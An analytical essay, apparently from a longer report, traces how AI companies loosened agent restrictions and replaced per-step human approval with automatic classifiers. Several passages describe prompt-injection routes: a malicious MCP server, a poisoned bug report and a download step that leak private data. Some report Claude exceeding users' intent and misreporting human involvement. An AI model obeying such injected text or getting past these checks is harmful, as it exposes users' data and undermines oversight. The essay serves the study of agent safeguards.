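Before MCP, an AI company could list the tools in its own chatbot. It might have built them or, as with ChatGPT plugins, admitted them to a store. With MCP, a user can connect a server that the company has never examined. When MCP launched, Willison described how users could already set up the Claude Desktop app to run additional servers. An employer can also connect its internal databases, which the company that trained the model may not know exist.

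The number of possible tool combinations limits what a company can learn from tests before release. With 10,000 servers, almost 50 million pairs are possible. Most are harmless or pointless, but sometimes the combination creates the danger. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT plugins combined a tool that read a web page with another that read the user's email. Either tool might have seemed safe if tested separately.

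MCP's separation of servers only partly protects each server's data from the others. A malicious server can't read another server's data directly, but the model receives results from both in one conversation. The malicious server can therefore return text that causes the model to request private data from the other server and send it back in a later tool call. The host has to detect or block this, since each server receives only its own part of the exchange.

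A company that supports an open standard can still set the rules for its own host. It can restrict users to approved servers, ask for permission before each action, or let an employer's administrators decide. But it gives up control over other companies' hosts. If it sells access to its model, another developer can build a host around the model with looser rules and connect the same servers to it.

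The option to add MCP servers also shifts some responsibility to people who may know little about the risks. A user who installs a calendar server may not consider that a stranger's invitation could contain instructions for the model. But an employer may understand its own systems better than an AI company does and may choose safer connections for them.

### New training or a new connection

The development of computer use shows that AI products gain tools over time, but it doesn't show that developers can easily turn a finished adviser into an agent. Anthropic had to train Claude to count pixels and operate programs, and reported a great deal of trial and error. The upgraded model had the same name as the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet but different weights. OpenAI also trained a special model for Operator.

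Results for o3 suggest that outside developers can do some of the work of improving a model's computer use. With a limit of 100 steps, o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks in Yutori's list by itself and between 51.0% and 56.0% in scaffolds from other organisations. Those organisations could not change o3's weights, but at least one of the scaffolds, Jedi, added a smaller model trained specifically to locate items on a screen. That approach still required new training, though OpenAI didn't have to do it.

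MCP supports the stronger claim. Anthropic released it about a month after the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and users could connect that model to new services without waiting for another version. Each new server written today also adds to what existing models can do. But MCP made it easy to add tools because Claude had already learned to make tool calls. It would have been less useful for a model that had learned only to converse.

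Giving agents access to software was also much easier than making them reliable. A developer could connect Claude to almost any desktop program in October 2024, yet two years later the best agents still failed most of the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Companies therefore have a reason to keep some limits, even when they could remove them just by changing settings.

The premise that companies must convert advisers into agents is becoming less relevant to new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta now report computer-use scores for their general models, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* made the skill a selling point again in November 2026. A company that sells one of these models as an adviser doesn't have to convert it later, because the model has already learned to act and only the product's settings prevent it from doing so.

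## What became of the restrictions set at launch

According to the argument about commercial pressure, companies will loosen a product's settings after release when only those settings keep a model from acting. It is fairer to test this prediction by tracking all the limits that companies announced at launch, because choosing only those they later loosened would make the prediction look more accurate than it is.

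Four launches came with a list of restrictions: ChatGPT plugins in March 2023, Claude's computer use in October 2024, OpenAI's cloud programming agent Codex in May 2025, and, later in 2025, the connectors that linked ChatGPT to outside services through MCP. The table includes every limit the companies set at launch on what the model could reach, change or keep. It leaves out monitoring, content filters and caps on time or request rates, because outsiders can rarely see how a company later sets them.

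| Launch | Limit | Outcome by late 2026 | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins | Browser could fetch pages but not submit forms | Loosened, July 2025 | Pauses for the user's confirmation |
| Plugins | Browser obeyed websites' robots.txt files | Loosened, December 2025 | Nothing |
| Plugins | Browser fetched pages only for a user, with no automatic crawling | Kept | – |
| Plugins | Code ran without internet access | Kept in ordinary chats; loosened in ChatGPT Work by August 2026 | Unclear |
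| Plugins | Files lasted for one conversation | Loosened in ChatGPT Work by August 2026 | Unclear |
| Computer use | Nudges away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites | Unclear | Unclear |
| Codex | No internet access while the agent worked | Loosened on 3 June 2025 by making access optional; still off by default | Lists of permitted sites and request types |
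| Codex | No access to the user's own computer | Kept in the cloud version | – |
| Codex | User reviews changes before adopting them | Kept as advice | – |
| Connectors | Connected services could only supply information | Loosened, September 2025; kept for deep research | Confirmation of changes |

OpenAI loosened six of the ten limits at least in part and kept three. It is unclear what happened to the remaining one, Anthropic's nudges. No limit clearly became tighter.

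The table leans towards loosening for a reason unrelated to commerce. A browser that can only read pages can hardly be restricted further, so almost any change to it counts as loosening. Companies would show extra caution by withdrawing features or adding safety settings, and OpenAI has done both. Three of the four launches are also OpenAI's, and companies choose which limits to publish. The ten rows can show that announced limits often don't last, but not how often this happens across the industry or what happened to unannounced limits.

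### From reading pages to filling in forms

In 2023, OpenAI kept ChatGPT's browser from submitting forms because such operations have "more surface area for security and safety issues". Software enforced the limit, so a form submission would fail regardless of what the model wrote.

The ban on submitting forms lasted about 28 months, until ChatGPT agent arrived with a browser that could click and type. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent would pause for clarification or confirmation "when needed". This safeguard is more flexible than a ban, but it depends on the agent's judgement of when the user needs to confirm, which an attacker can try to influence through prompt injection.

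OpenAI has since retired ChatGPT agent in favour of ChatGPT Work, a product for longer tasks that it announced in July 2026. Its cloud browser can also use websites that require a login. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains why this appeals to the reviewer, who spends hours clicking around such sites to look at analytics or check whether sponsors have booked a podcast. OpenAI thus dropped the read-only limit but added a narrower protection. The user signs in on a virtual computer, and the model never receives the password.

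The 28 months are weak evidence of restraint, because for most of that time OpenAI had no model that could operate a website well. Once it did, it first sold the ability in a separate product, Operator, and added it to ChatGPT six months later.

The browser's compliance with robots.txt is a better test, since ignoring these files requires no new ability. A robots.txt file lists the pages that a website's owner wants automated visitors to leave alone. OpenAI's 2023 browser followed these files, so users sometimes saw a "click failed" message. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed the commitment to follow them from its documentation, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI now writes that the rules "may not apply" because users initiate these visits.

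The stated reason already applied in 2023, when OpenAI wrote that the browser would act only on behalf of users, yet the browser obeyed the files then. The reason may justify the new policy, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI changed the old one.

Search Engine Journal reports that, after the change, ChatGPT's page-fetching agent visited forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly listed them. Perplexity generally ignores the files for the same reason as OpenAI, while Anthropic states that all three of its bots respect them. A company can therefore keep this limit and still sell an assistant that reads the web. The change mostly disadvantages website owners, who are often not OpenAI's customers.

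OpenAI still says that it does not use this agent for automatic crawling. But ChatGPT users can now schedule prompts to run later, and someone who schedules a daily news search initiates each visit only in a loose sense. The limit therefore covers less than it did, although its wording has not changed.

### Code without a network

OpenAI called the lack of internet access in its 2023 code sandbox "the right initial tradeoff", which suggests it expected to reconsider. Willison (2026) tested the sandbox and reported in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* that, as of January 2026, programs in it still could not contact the internet directly. However, ChatGPT could install software packages through an intermediary that OpenAI controlled, and it could download files from the web.

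Willison tested whether a prompt injection could use the download tool to leak private data in a web address. When he had ChatGPT build such an address, the tool refused it because it had not appeared earlier in the conversation. A different tool let through a short string of added text but blocked a longer one that contained the earlier conversation. OpenAI had made two narrow exceptions to the restriction and put a check on at least one of them, but Willison could find no documentation of the changes or stated reason for them.

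By August, ordinary chats seemed to have lost the ability to install packages, according to The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), which summarises Willison's later findings. ChatGPT Work was much less restricted. It could copy code from GitHub, install packages, communicate with outside services and keep files from one session to the next. Its default settings appeared to allow access to every website. Claude's equivalent had allowed internet access since September 2025, but only to a short list of sites.

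ChatGPT Work combines private data, material from strangers and a way to send information out. Willison calls this the "lethal trifecta", because a prompt injection needs all three to steal data. OpenAI had not explained how Work defends against such attacks. Willison expected Work to use the automatic reviewer from Codex but had no confirmation.

Of the restrictions in the table that are still in place, the limit on ordinary chats is the most impressive. OpenAI could have given those chats a network connection without a better model, but it has declined to for more than three years. Keeping the limit may now cost the company little, though, because customers who want the connection can use Work, which requires a subscription of at least $20 a month.

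### Eighteen days of Codex

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* accompanied the launch of Codex on 16 May 2025 and identified four risks: harmful requests, coding mistakes, prompt injection and false claims to have finished a task. The lack of internet access was a safeguard against the first three. Without a connection, the agent could not attack other computers, delete a remote database or send a customer's code to a stranger. Codex could still download software during setup, before the model took control.

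Eighteen days later, OpenAI let users give the agent internet access while it worked, according to an update to *Introducing Codex* (2025). Techzine reported that Codex could use the connection to install software, among other things. Altman said access was off by default, there were "complex tradeoffs" and people should read about the risks carefully.

Users who turn on internet access for Codex can limit it to chosen websites and to requests that only fetch information. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a case in which a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug. The report includes a command, disguised as a step for reproducing the bug, that sends the user's latest code description to an attacker. Allowing only requests that fetch information would block that command.

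Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, thought the approach sensible but noted that the preset list of common software sites contained 71 domains, any of which might let an attacker extract data. According to the documentation, internet access is still off by default.

An optional safeguard works better against some risks than others. A user who worries about prompt injection has good reason to leave the connection off or restrict it. But a user who wants to attack someone else's computer can turn it on, so the block no longer protects third parties from that user. OpenAI then has to rely on its monitoring and on the model's training to refuse such requests. In the company's tests, the trained model refused 97% to 98% of malware requests. The connection also makes the user's review at the end of a task less effective, because the user can't retrieve data that the agent has already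 sent.

Eighteen days of public use can't have produced much evidence that internet access was safe, so the change doesn't fit the gradual route Karnofsky described. But OpenAI may have planned it before launch, and internet access stayed off for everyone who didn't change the default setting. Some customers wanted the option. When the setting temporarily disappeared in late June, a contributor to the forum thread *Codex missing internet access controls* called internet access the only reason to choose Codex over its rivals.

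OpenAI's cloud programming agent kept its ban on reaching the user's own computer, but the ban never applied to all of the company's programming agents. A month before the cloud version launched, OpenAI had released Codex CLI, which runs on the user's machine. In the safety document for the cloud version, OpenAI warned that an agent running locally could accidentally destroy data or misconfigure the device. By July 2026, the desktop version of ChatGPT Work could also use local files and applications with the user's permission. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* describes its local mode as essentially Codex with a friendlier appearance.

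### Connectors that can make changes

OpenAI first presented custom connectors, in its *MCP connector interest form*, as a way for its models to "read, reason and cite data" from other services. Connectors started out more restricted than the plugins of 2023, some of which could place orders. In September 2025, OpenAI added a developer mode that let ChatGPT also make changes through connectors, such as updating a company's project tracker or writing to its database. InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* called this a long-requested feature.

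OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes the mode as "powerful but dangerous" and warns that a mistake could destroy data. By default, the user has to confirm every action that changes something, though ChatGPT can remember an approval for the rest of a conversation. ChatGPT treats a tool as able to make changes unless it is labelled read-only. This is cautious, but whoever runs the server sets the label, so the rule offers little protection against a dishonest operator.

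OpenAI later loosened the restrictions again. By October 2026, users no longer had to turn on developer mode before adding a server and instead acknowledged a risk warning for each one, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT "may ask" users to confirm a change, depending on the app's permissions, the context and the possible impact. Within about a year, OpenAI had gone from banning changes to asking for confirmation by default, and then to asking in some cases.

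Other parts of the system are stricter. ChatGPT blocks some especially risky actions without offering the user a choice. In workplaces, it uses a fixed copy of each server's list of tools, and an administrator has to approve any update. This prevents a server's owner from adding a dangerous tool after the employer has checked the list. Deep research, a feature that compiles long reports, can still use custom connectors only to read data.

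It is less clear what individual subscribers can do. According to the developer mode page, Plus and Pro subscribers can use tools that make changes, but according to the newer help page, Pro users have read-only access. The restrictions have therefore loosened most clearly for business customers.

### Anthropic's nudges

Anthropic released computer use two weeks before the November 2024 US elections. It set up systems to nudge Claude away from creating and posting social media content, registering web domains and interacting with government websites. It also monitored requests for election-related activity, and promised to keep adjusting these measures during the public test.

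It is unclear whether the nudges still operate. Anyone can find the Codex internet switch on a settings page, but a nudge works through the model's behaviour or through software that customers can't see. Successfully registering a domain today would not prove that the nudges had been removed, since a nudge discourages an action without forbidding it. Anthropic was also worried about a particular election, so it could have dropped the measures afterwards without becoming less cautious about computer use in general.

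### Restrictions that OpenAI added

OpenAI has sometimes withdrawn a tool after releasing it. On 3 July 2023, it switched off ChatGPT's browser, about seven weeks after it began opening the feature to all paying users. According to CMSWire's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT Bing web browser plugin*, the company had found that ChatGPT might reproduce the full text of a web page when a user asked for it. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall flaw* (2023) quotes OpenAI as saying it wanted to "do right by content owners". OpenAI later restored browsing.

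The episode shows that OpenAI was willing to withdraw a paid feature that harmed others. But the problem was copying rather than unwanted actions, and the company's later change to its robots.txt policy suggests that its deference to website owners had limits.

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations, an optional setting that restricts tools because of their security risks. The setting launched on 13 February and was extended to personal accounts in June. It turns off live web access, deep research, agent mode, live connectors and file downloads, although workplace administrators can allow selected apps. ChatGPT can then browse only stored copies of web pages, which makes it more restricted than the browser of March 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the restrictions as deterministic, meaning that fixed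 rules enforce them, so an attacker can't get round them by manipulating a model's output.

Lockdown Mode restores strict limits for customers who choose them and leaves everyone else's tools in place. OpenAI says that most users don't need it. Willison (2026) concluded from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. He also quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who accepted that the mode makes ChatGPT less useful but considered this worthwhile for people at higher risk.

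The Elevated Risk labels, which OpenAI introduced on the same day, warn users but don't restrict anything. They appear on features whose risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, including internet access in Codex. OpenAI had therefore been offering that access for eight months while it still considered those risks unresolved. It plans to remove a label once security has improved enough.

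OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* says that the company's standard warranties don't cover labelled features, and that users should turn them on only if they accept the additional risks. Users may therefore bear more of the loss when something goes wrong, which would give OpenAI less reason to pay for checks.

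## From approving each step to letting the system run

An agent can gain autonomy without gaining any tools. Claude Code is the best-documented example, because Anthropic has published data on how people supervise the agent and explained why it changed the way the agent asks for approval.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, drew on millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions. Through its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their software, it had data from thousands of customers but could see only one tool call at a time, so it randomly sampled 998,481 calls. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the records instead of having staff inspect them.

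Claude Code still asked for approval by default at the time, as *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an outside survey of agent products, also recorded. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The data cover only users who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been keener on automation from the start, so the gap may exaggerate how much a typical user changes with experience.

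Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concluded that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* pointed out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

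Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users may also interrupt too late, noticing a bad command only after Claude has run it.

Anthropic described the rise in auto-approval as a steady accumulation of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving. Anthropic's data can't show whether users acted from trust or impatience, since both lead a user to change the same setting.

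In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, though some may have been part of tests.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and often restore an earlier version if it doesn't. Anthropic accepts that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an agent's work can take a lot of effort.

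### Longer runs and the deployment overhang

The median turn in Claude Code stayed close to 45 seconds throughout the study, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was smooth across new model releases. If model ability alone determined how long people let Claude work, the figure should have jumped after each release. Anthropic suggests that users were also gaining trust and setting more ambitious tasks, and that the product around the model was improving.

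Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they are given, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It cites the evaluation organisation METR, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, only one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

These two figures don't measure the size of the gap, because METR's five hours is the time a person would need, and Claude may finish the same task much faster. A model that fails half the time also needs someone to check its work, so part of the gap may be sensible caution. Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, though the models also improved over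 that period.

If there is an overhang, a company under commercial pressure can increase autonomy just by changing the product, without waiting for a better model. However, smooth growth in session length may not be strong evidence of an overhang. Users need time to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden improvement in ability might lengthen their sessions only gradually.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses an analytics firm's data on Claude Code, shows a clearer change after a new model's release. With Opus 4.6, the longest 0.1% of turns consistently lasted roughly 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. Some of this time was spent waiting. One agent, for example, ran for more than three hours because automated software checks had not finished.

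Anthropic's figure for the length of the longest turns fell somewhat after mid-January. The company thinks this may be because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work tasks. This length therefore depends on who uses the product and for what, as well as on users' trust and the model's ability. Its smooth growth is reasonable evidence that ability isn't the only cause, but it doesn't show how much each of the other factors contributed.

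### From permission prompts to an automatic check

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to permission prompts after seeing many of them. Security researchers knew of similar problems long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 showing that few people read or understood permission screens when installing apps, and that people readily accepted consent forms that looked familiar. Agents make the problem worse because a prompt may not give users enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but the program could do anything.

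Anthropic described Claude Code's approval prompts as a safe default, but said they prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. The company had already offered an optional sandbox to address this. In March 2026, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced another option, in which a second model decides whether an action may go ahead.

In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. Before it runs most other commands or contacts an outside service, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the action. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews it again with more careful reasoning.

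The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. It doesn't receive tool results either, so a prompt injection hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system refers the decision to the user.

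In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program. Claude finds the branches on a shared server and tries to delete them. The classifier should block the command, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer and the deletion can't be undone.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who checked every action carefully, and recommended using it in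 isolated environments.

Less than five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on its individual and small-team plans would start in auto mode. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August 2026. Anthropic also stopped charging these customers for the computing that the classifier uses.

Users could keep manual approval, and Anthropic still recommended it for high-stakes changes to live systems. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, including those for large businesses. Some actions still need a person's approval in every mode, such as those the user has specifically told Claude Code to ask about.

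On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and small-team plans. Permission prompts, once the normal way to supervise Claude Code, had already become an option there and would soon become one in most other Claude apps.

### How much human approval was achieving

Anthropic begins its case for the new default with how people used the old one. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval before starting work. People evidently do push back on some requests, although they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because it is dangerous.

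A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Many other users had written rules that let Claude run any program in Python or a similar language, which Anthropic considers almost the same as letting it run anything. Auto mode adds a check for these users, and removes human approval only for people who were still giving it.

Anthropic also reported that auto mode users at its business customers submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. This comparison is observational, so auto mode may not have caused the difference. For example, the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the code.

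Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in a specially prepared environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command.

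The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which lets readers work out the full results.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve every command would have stopped 943 of them, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers became less careful as a session went on, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's results didn't change with the length of the session.

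However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files, and they didn't know the code as well as its owner would. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful, but it might also have led them to assume the environment was safe. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study provides little evidence about whether people learn from a mistake. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side blocked, which matters because a reviewer can catch more dangerous commands by rejecting more commands overall.

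Anthropic was also testing its own product and had an interest in the result. But the gap is so large that only severe flaws in the study could reverse it. Even if programmers working on their own code caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 54%. The experiment is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because it shows what people do when they should refuse.

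A careful reviewer who reads every command and catches 95% of the dangerous ones, however, would lose some protection by switching to auto mode. Under the break-even rule for dropping review, that person should keep approving actions when a mistake would be serious enough.

Between May and June 2026, Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the overall risk in either mode. For example, if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor reasons, a smaller share of those sessions would contain serious harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

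### Outside evidence

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional background in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

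People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language rather than as computer commands, and were judging everyday matters they understood. Most approved an unnecessary call to the airport, but only about a fifth let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling. Human approval can therefore be a useful safeguard when the prompts are few and clear.

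In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the others to the user, which reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10. The model referred all seven unwanted actions, but users blocked only 53.9% of them, so seeing fewer prompts did not make users noticeably better at judging them. A third group set rules in advance about spending, sending, deleting and private data. They mostly chose to be asked each time, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

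*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had not told the user enough to make a good decision. People are more likely to report accidents than uneventful sessions, so the numbers don't show how risky each setting is. But they support Anthropic's claim that tiresome prompts can lead people to choose a more dangerous alternative.

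Anthropic commissioned two outside tests of auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models in auto mode against 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times, and none of the attacks succeeded.

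The Trajectory Labs result is impressive but provides little evidence about the classifier. Attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so nearly all the protection came from the models. The same test provides better evidence for OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with the reviewer, a reduction of about 69%.

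Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that an automatic check is better than constant prompts, but noted that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. In his example, the instructions that come with a piece of software include a step for the agent to download some files before testing it, and the program that downloads them secretly steals data. Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop this, because the command looks like an ordinary part of the task.

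### Other ways to reduce approvals

OpenAI added its equivalent, Auto-review, to Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected seven. After the rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. OpenAI says Codex now stops for approval about 200 times less often than before.

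OpenAI's documentation describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it doesn't enlarge the sandbox or turn on internet access. The agent's permissions do stay the same, but it gains autonomy because it can do more without a person's approval. The sandbox still limits the damage when the reviewer makes a mistake. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that it does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

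The programming agent Devin asks users to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that can return control to a person, who may change the details of an action before it goes ahead. Claude Code's users rejected plans 13 times as often as individual actions, which suggests that they take decisions about plans more seriously. But a sound plan can include a badly chosen command, so approving plans works best alongside some check on the actions.

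### Commercial demand or a better safeguard

One interpretation of this history is that Anthropic removed human approval because customers wanted agents to work without interruption. The company's announcements support this, since they promote longer unattended runs and more finished code. Anthropic also described auto mode as balancing users' dislike of interruptions with the need to avoid harm. OpenAI was just as open about its reasons. Trębacz and colleagues cite large productivity losses and write that a team of expert agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission.

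The other interpretation is that the prompts had stopped working and Anthropic replaced them with something better. The experiment supports this, as do the many sessions in which users had already bypassed the prompts. Anthropic also offered auto mode as an option for several months, tested it and strengthened it before changing the default. This is much closer to the gradual route Karnofsky recommended than OpenAI's decision to allow internet access in Codex after 18 days was.

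Both interpretations can be correct, because the same prompts were annoying customers and failing to protect them. This gives a company a commercial reason to look for a safer alternative, but also a reason to prefer one that interrupts people less. Anthropic could have worked harder to make the prompts rarer and easier to understand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current tools for supervising agents are poorly designed and demand more attention than people can give. If so, the testers did poorly partly because of how the prompts were designed, and not just because human attention is limited.

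Whether auto mode reduces harm overall also depends on how people respond to it. In the experiment, testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so the total getting through would fall unless Claude attempted about eight times as many as before. That seems unlikely for someone who uses Claude Code in the same way, but less so for a company that starts running dozens of agents overnight because nobody has to approve their actions. Auto mode also makes every customer depend on the same classifier. An attacker who finds a reliable way past it can use that method against all of them, whereas different human reviewers miss different things.

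A better test of Anthropic's motives would be a case where safety and convenience conflicted. It would count in the company's favour if it found that the classifier handled some type of action badly and brought back manual approval for it despite customers' objections. Anthropic has taken a smaller step of this kind by adding rules that stop auto mode from ever approving certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. To go ahead, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

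The October extension is harder to justify on safety grounds than the August change. Anthropic said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but it published data only about Claude Code. Users of its other apps may ask Claude to handle their email or documents, where they can't always undo a mistake as easily as in code. The closest evidence about such tasks is Yan's study, in which people who approved each action did much better than Anthropic's testers.

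## Whether money and competition explain the sequence

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said openly that customers want agents that interrupt them less. An admitted commercial motive can still be minor, because a company may cite demand for a feature it would have released anyway once its models could handle it. Launch dates, prices and sales figures are better evidence than these statements of how much money and competition mattered.

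### How quickly rivals copied one another

According to the competition premise, when one developer lets its models act, others follow. The table covers five features that at least three companies have offered. It measures time from the earliest launch among the listed companies, counting limited public tests as launches.

| Feature | Earliest launch | Faster rival | Slower rival |
|---|---|---|---|
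| Running code | OpenAI, 23 March 2023 | Google, 7 June 2023 (76 days) | Anthropic, 24 October 2024 (581 days) |
| Computer use | Anthropic, 22 October 2024 | OpenAI, 23 January 2025 (93 days) | Google, 7 October 2025 (350 days) |
| MCP support | Anthropic, 25 November 2024 | OpenAI, 25 March 2025 (120 days) | Google, 9 April 2025 (135 days) |
| Research agents | Google, December 2024 | OpenAI, February 2025 (about 2 months) | Anthropic, April 2025 (about 4 months) |
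| Agents in the user's own browser | Perplexity, July 2025 | Anthropic, August 2025 (about 1 month) | OpenAI, October 2025 (about 3 months) |

For each of the five features, at least one rival matched it within about four months. Slower rivals also sped up, taking 581 days to match a feature launched in 2023 but about three months to match one launched in 2025. Growing competition would produce this pattern, but five features is a small sample, and it includes only features that spread, so it leaves out any that rivals chose to ignore.

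The delays also depend on what counts as a match. *Bard is getting better at logic and reasoning* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023) announced that Google's chatbot could write and run code in the background, which made its answers to computational problems about 30% more accurate in internal tests. OpenAI presented Code Interpreter as a way to analyse a user's files, while Google did not present its feature that way. If the two features still count as a match, Google came first, because its feature went live 29 days before OpenAI opened Code Interpreter to all paying users.

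Anthropic's analysis tool ran JavaScript in the user's browser. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic introduces a new feature that lets it write data analysis* (2024) covered it on launch day. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic released a feature that ran Python and other programs on a server, which Willison thought made it much closer to Code Interpreter. Anthropic took 901 days if the count ends with that release.

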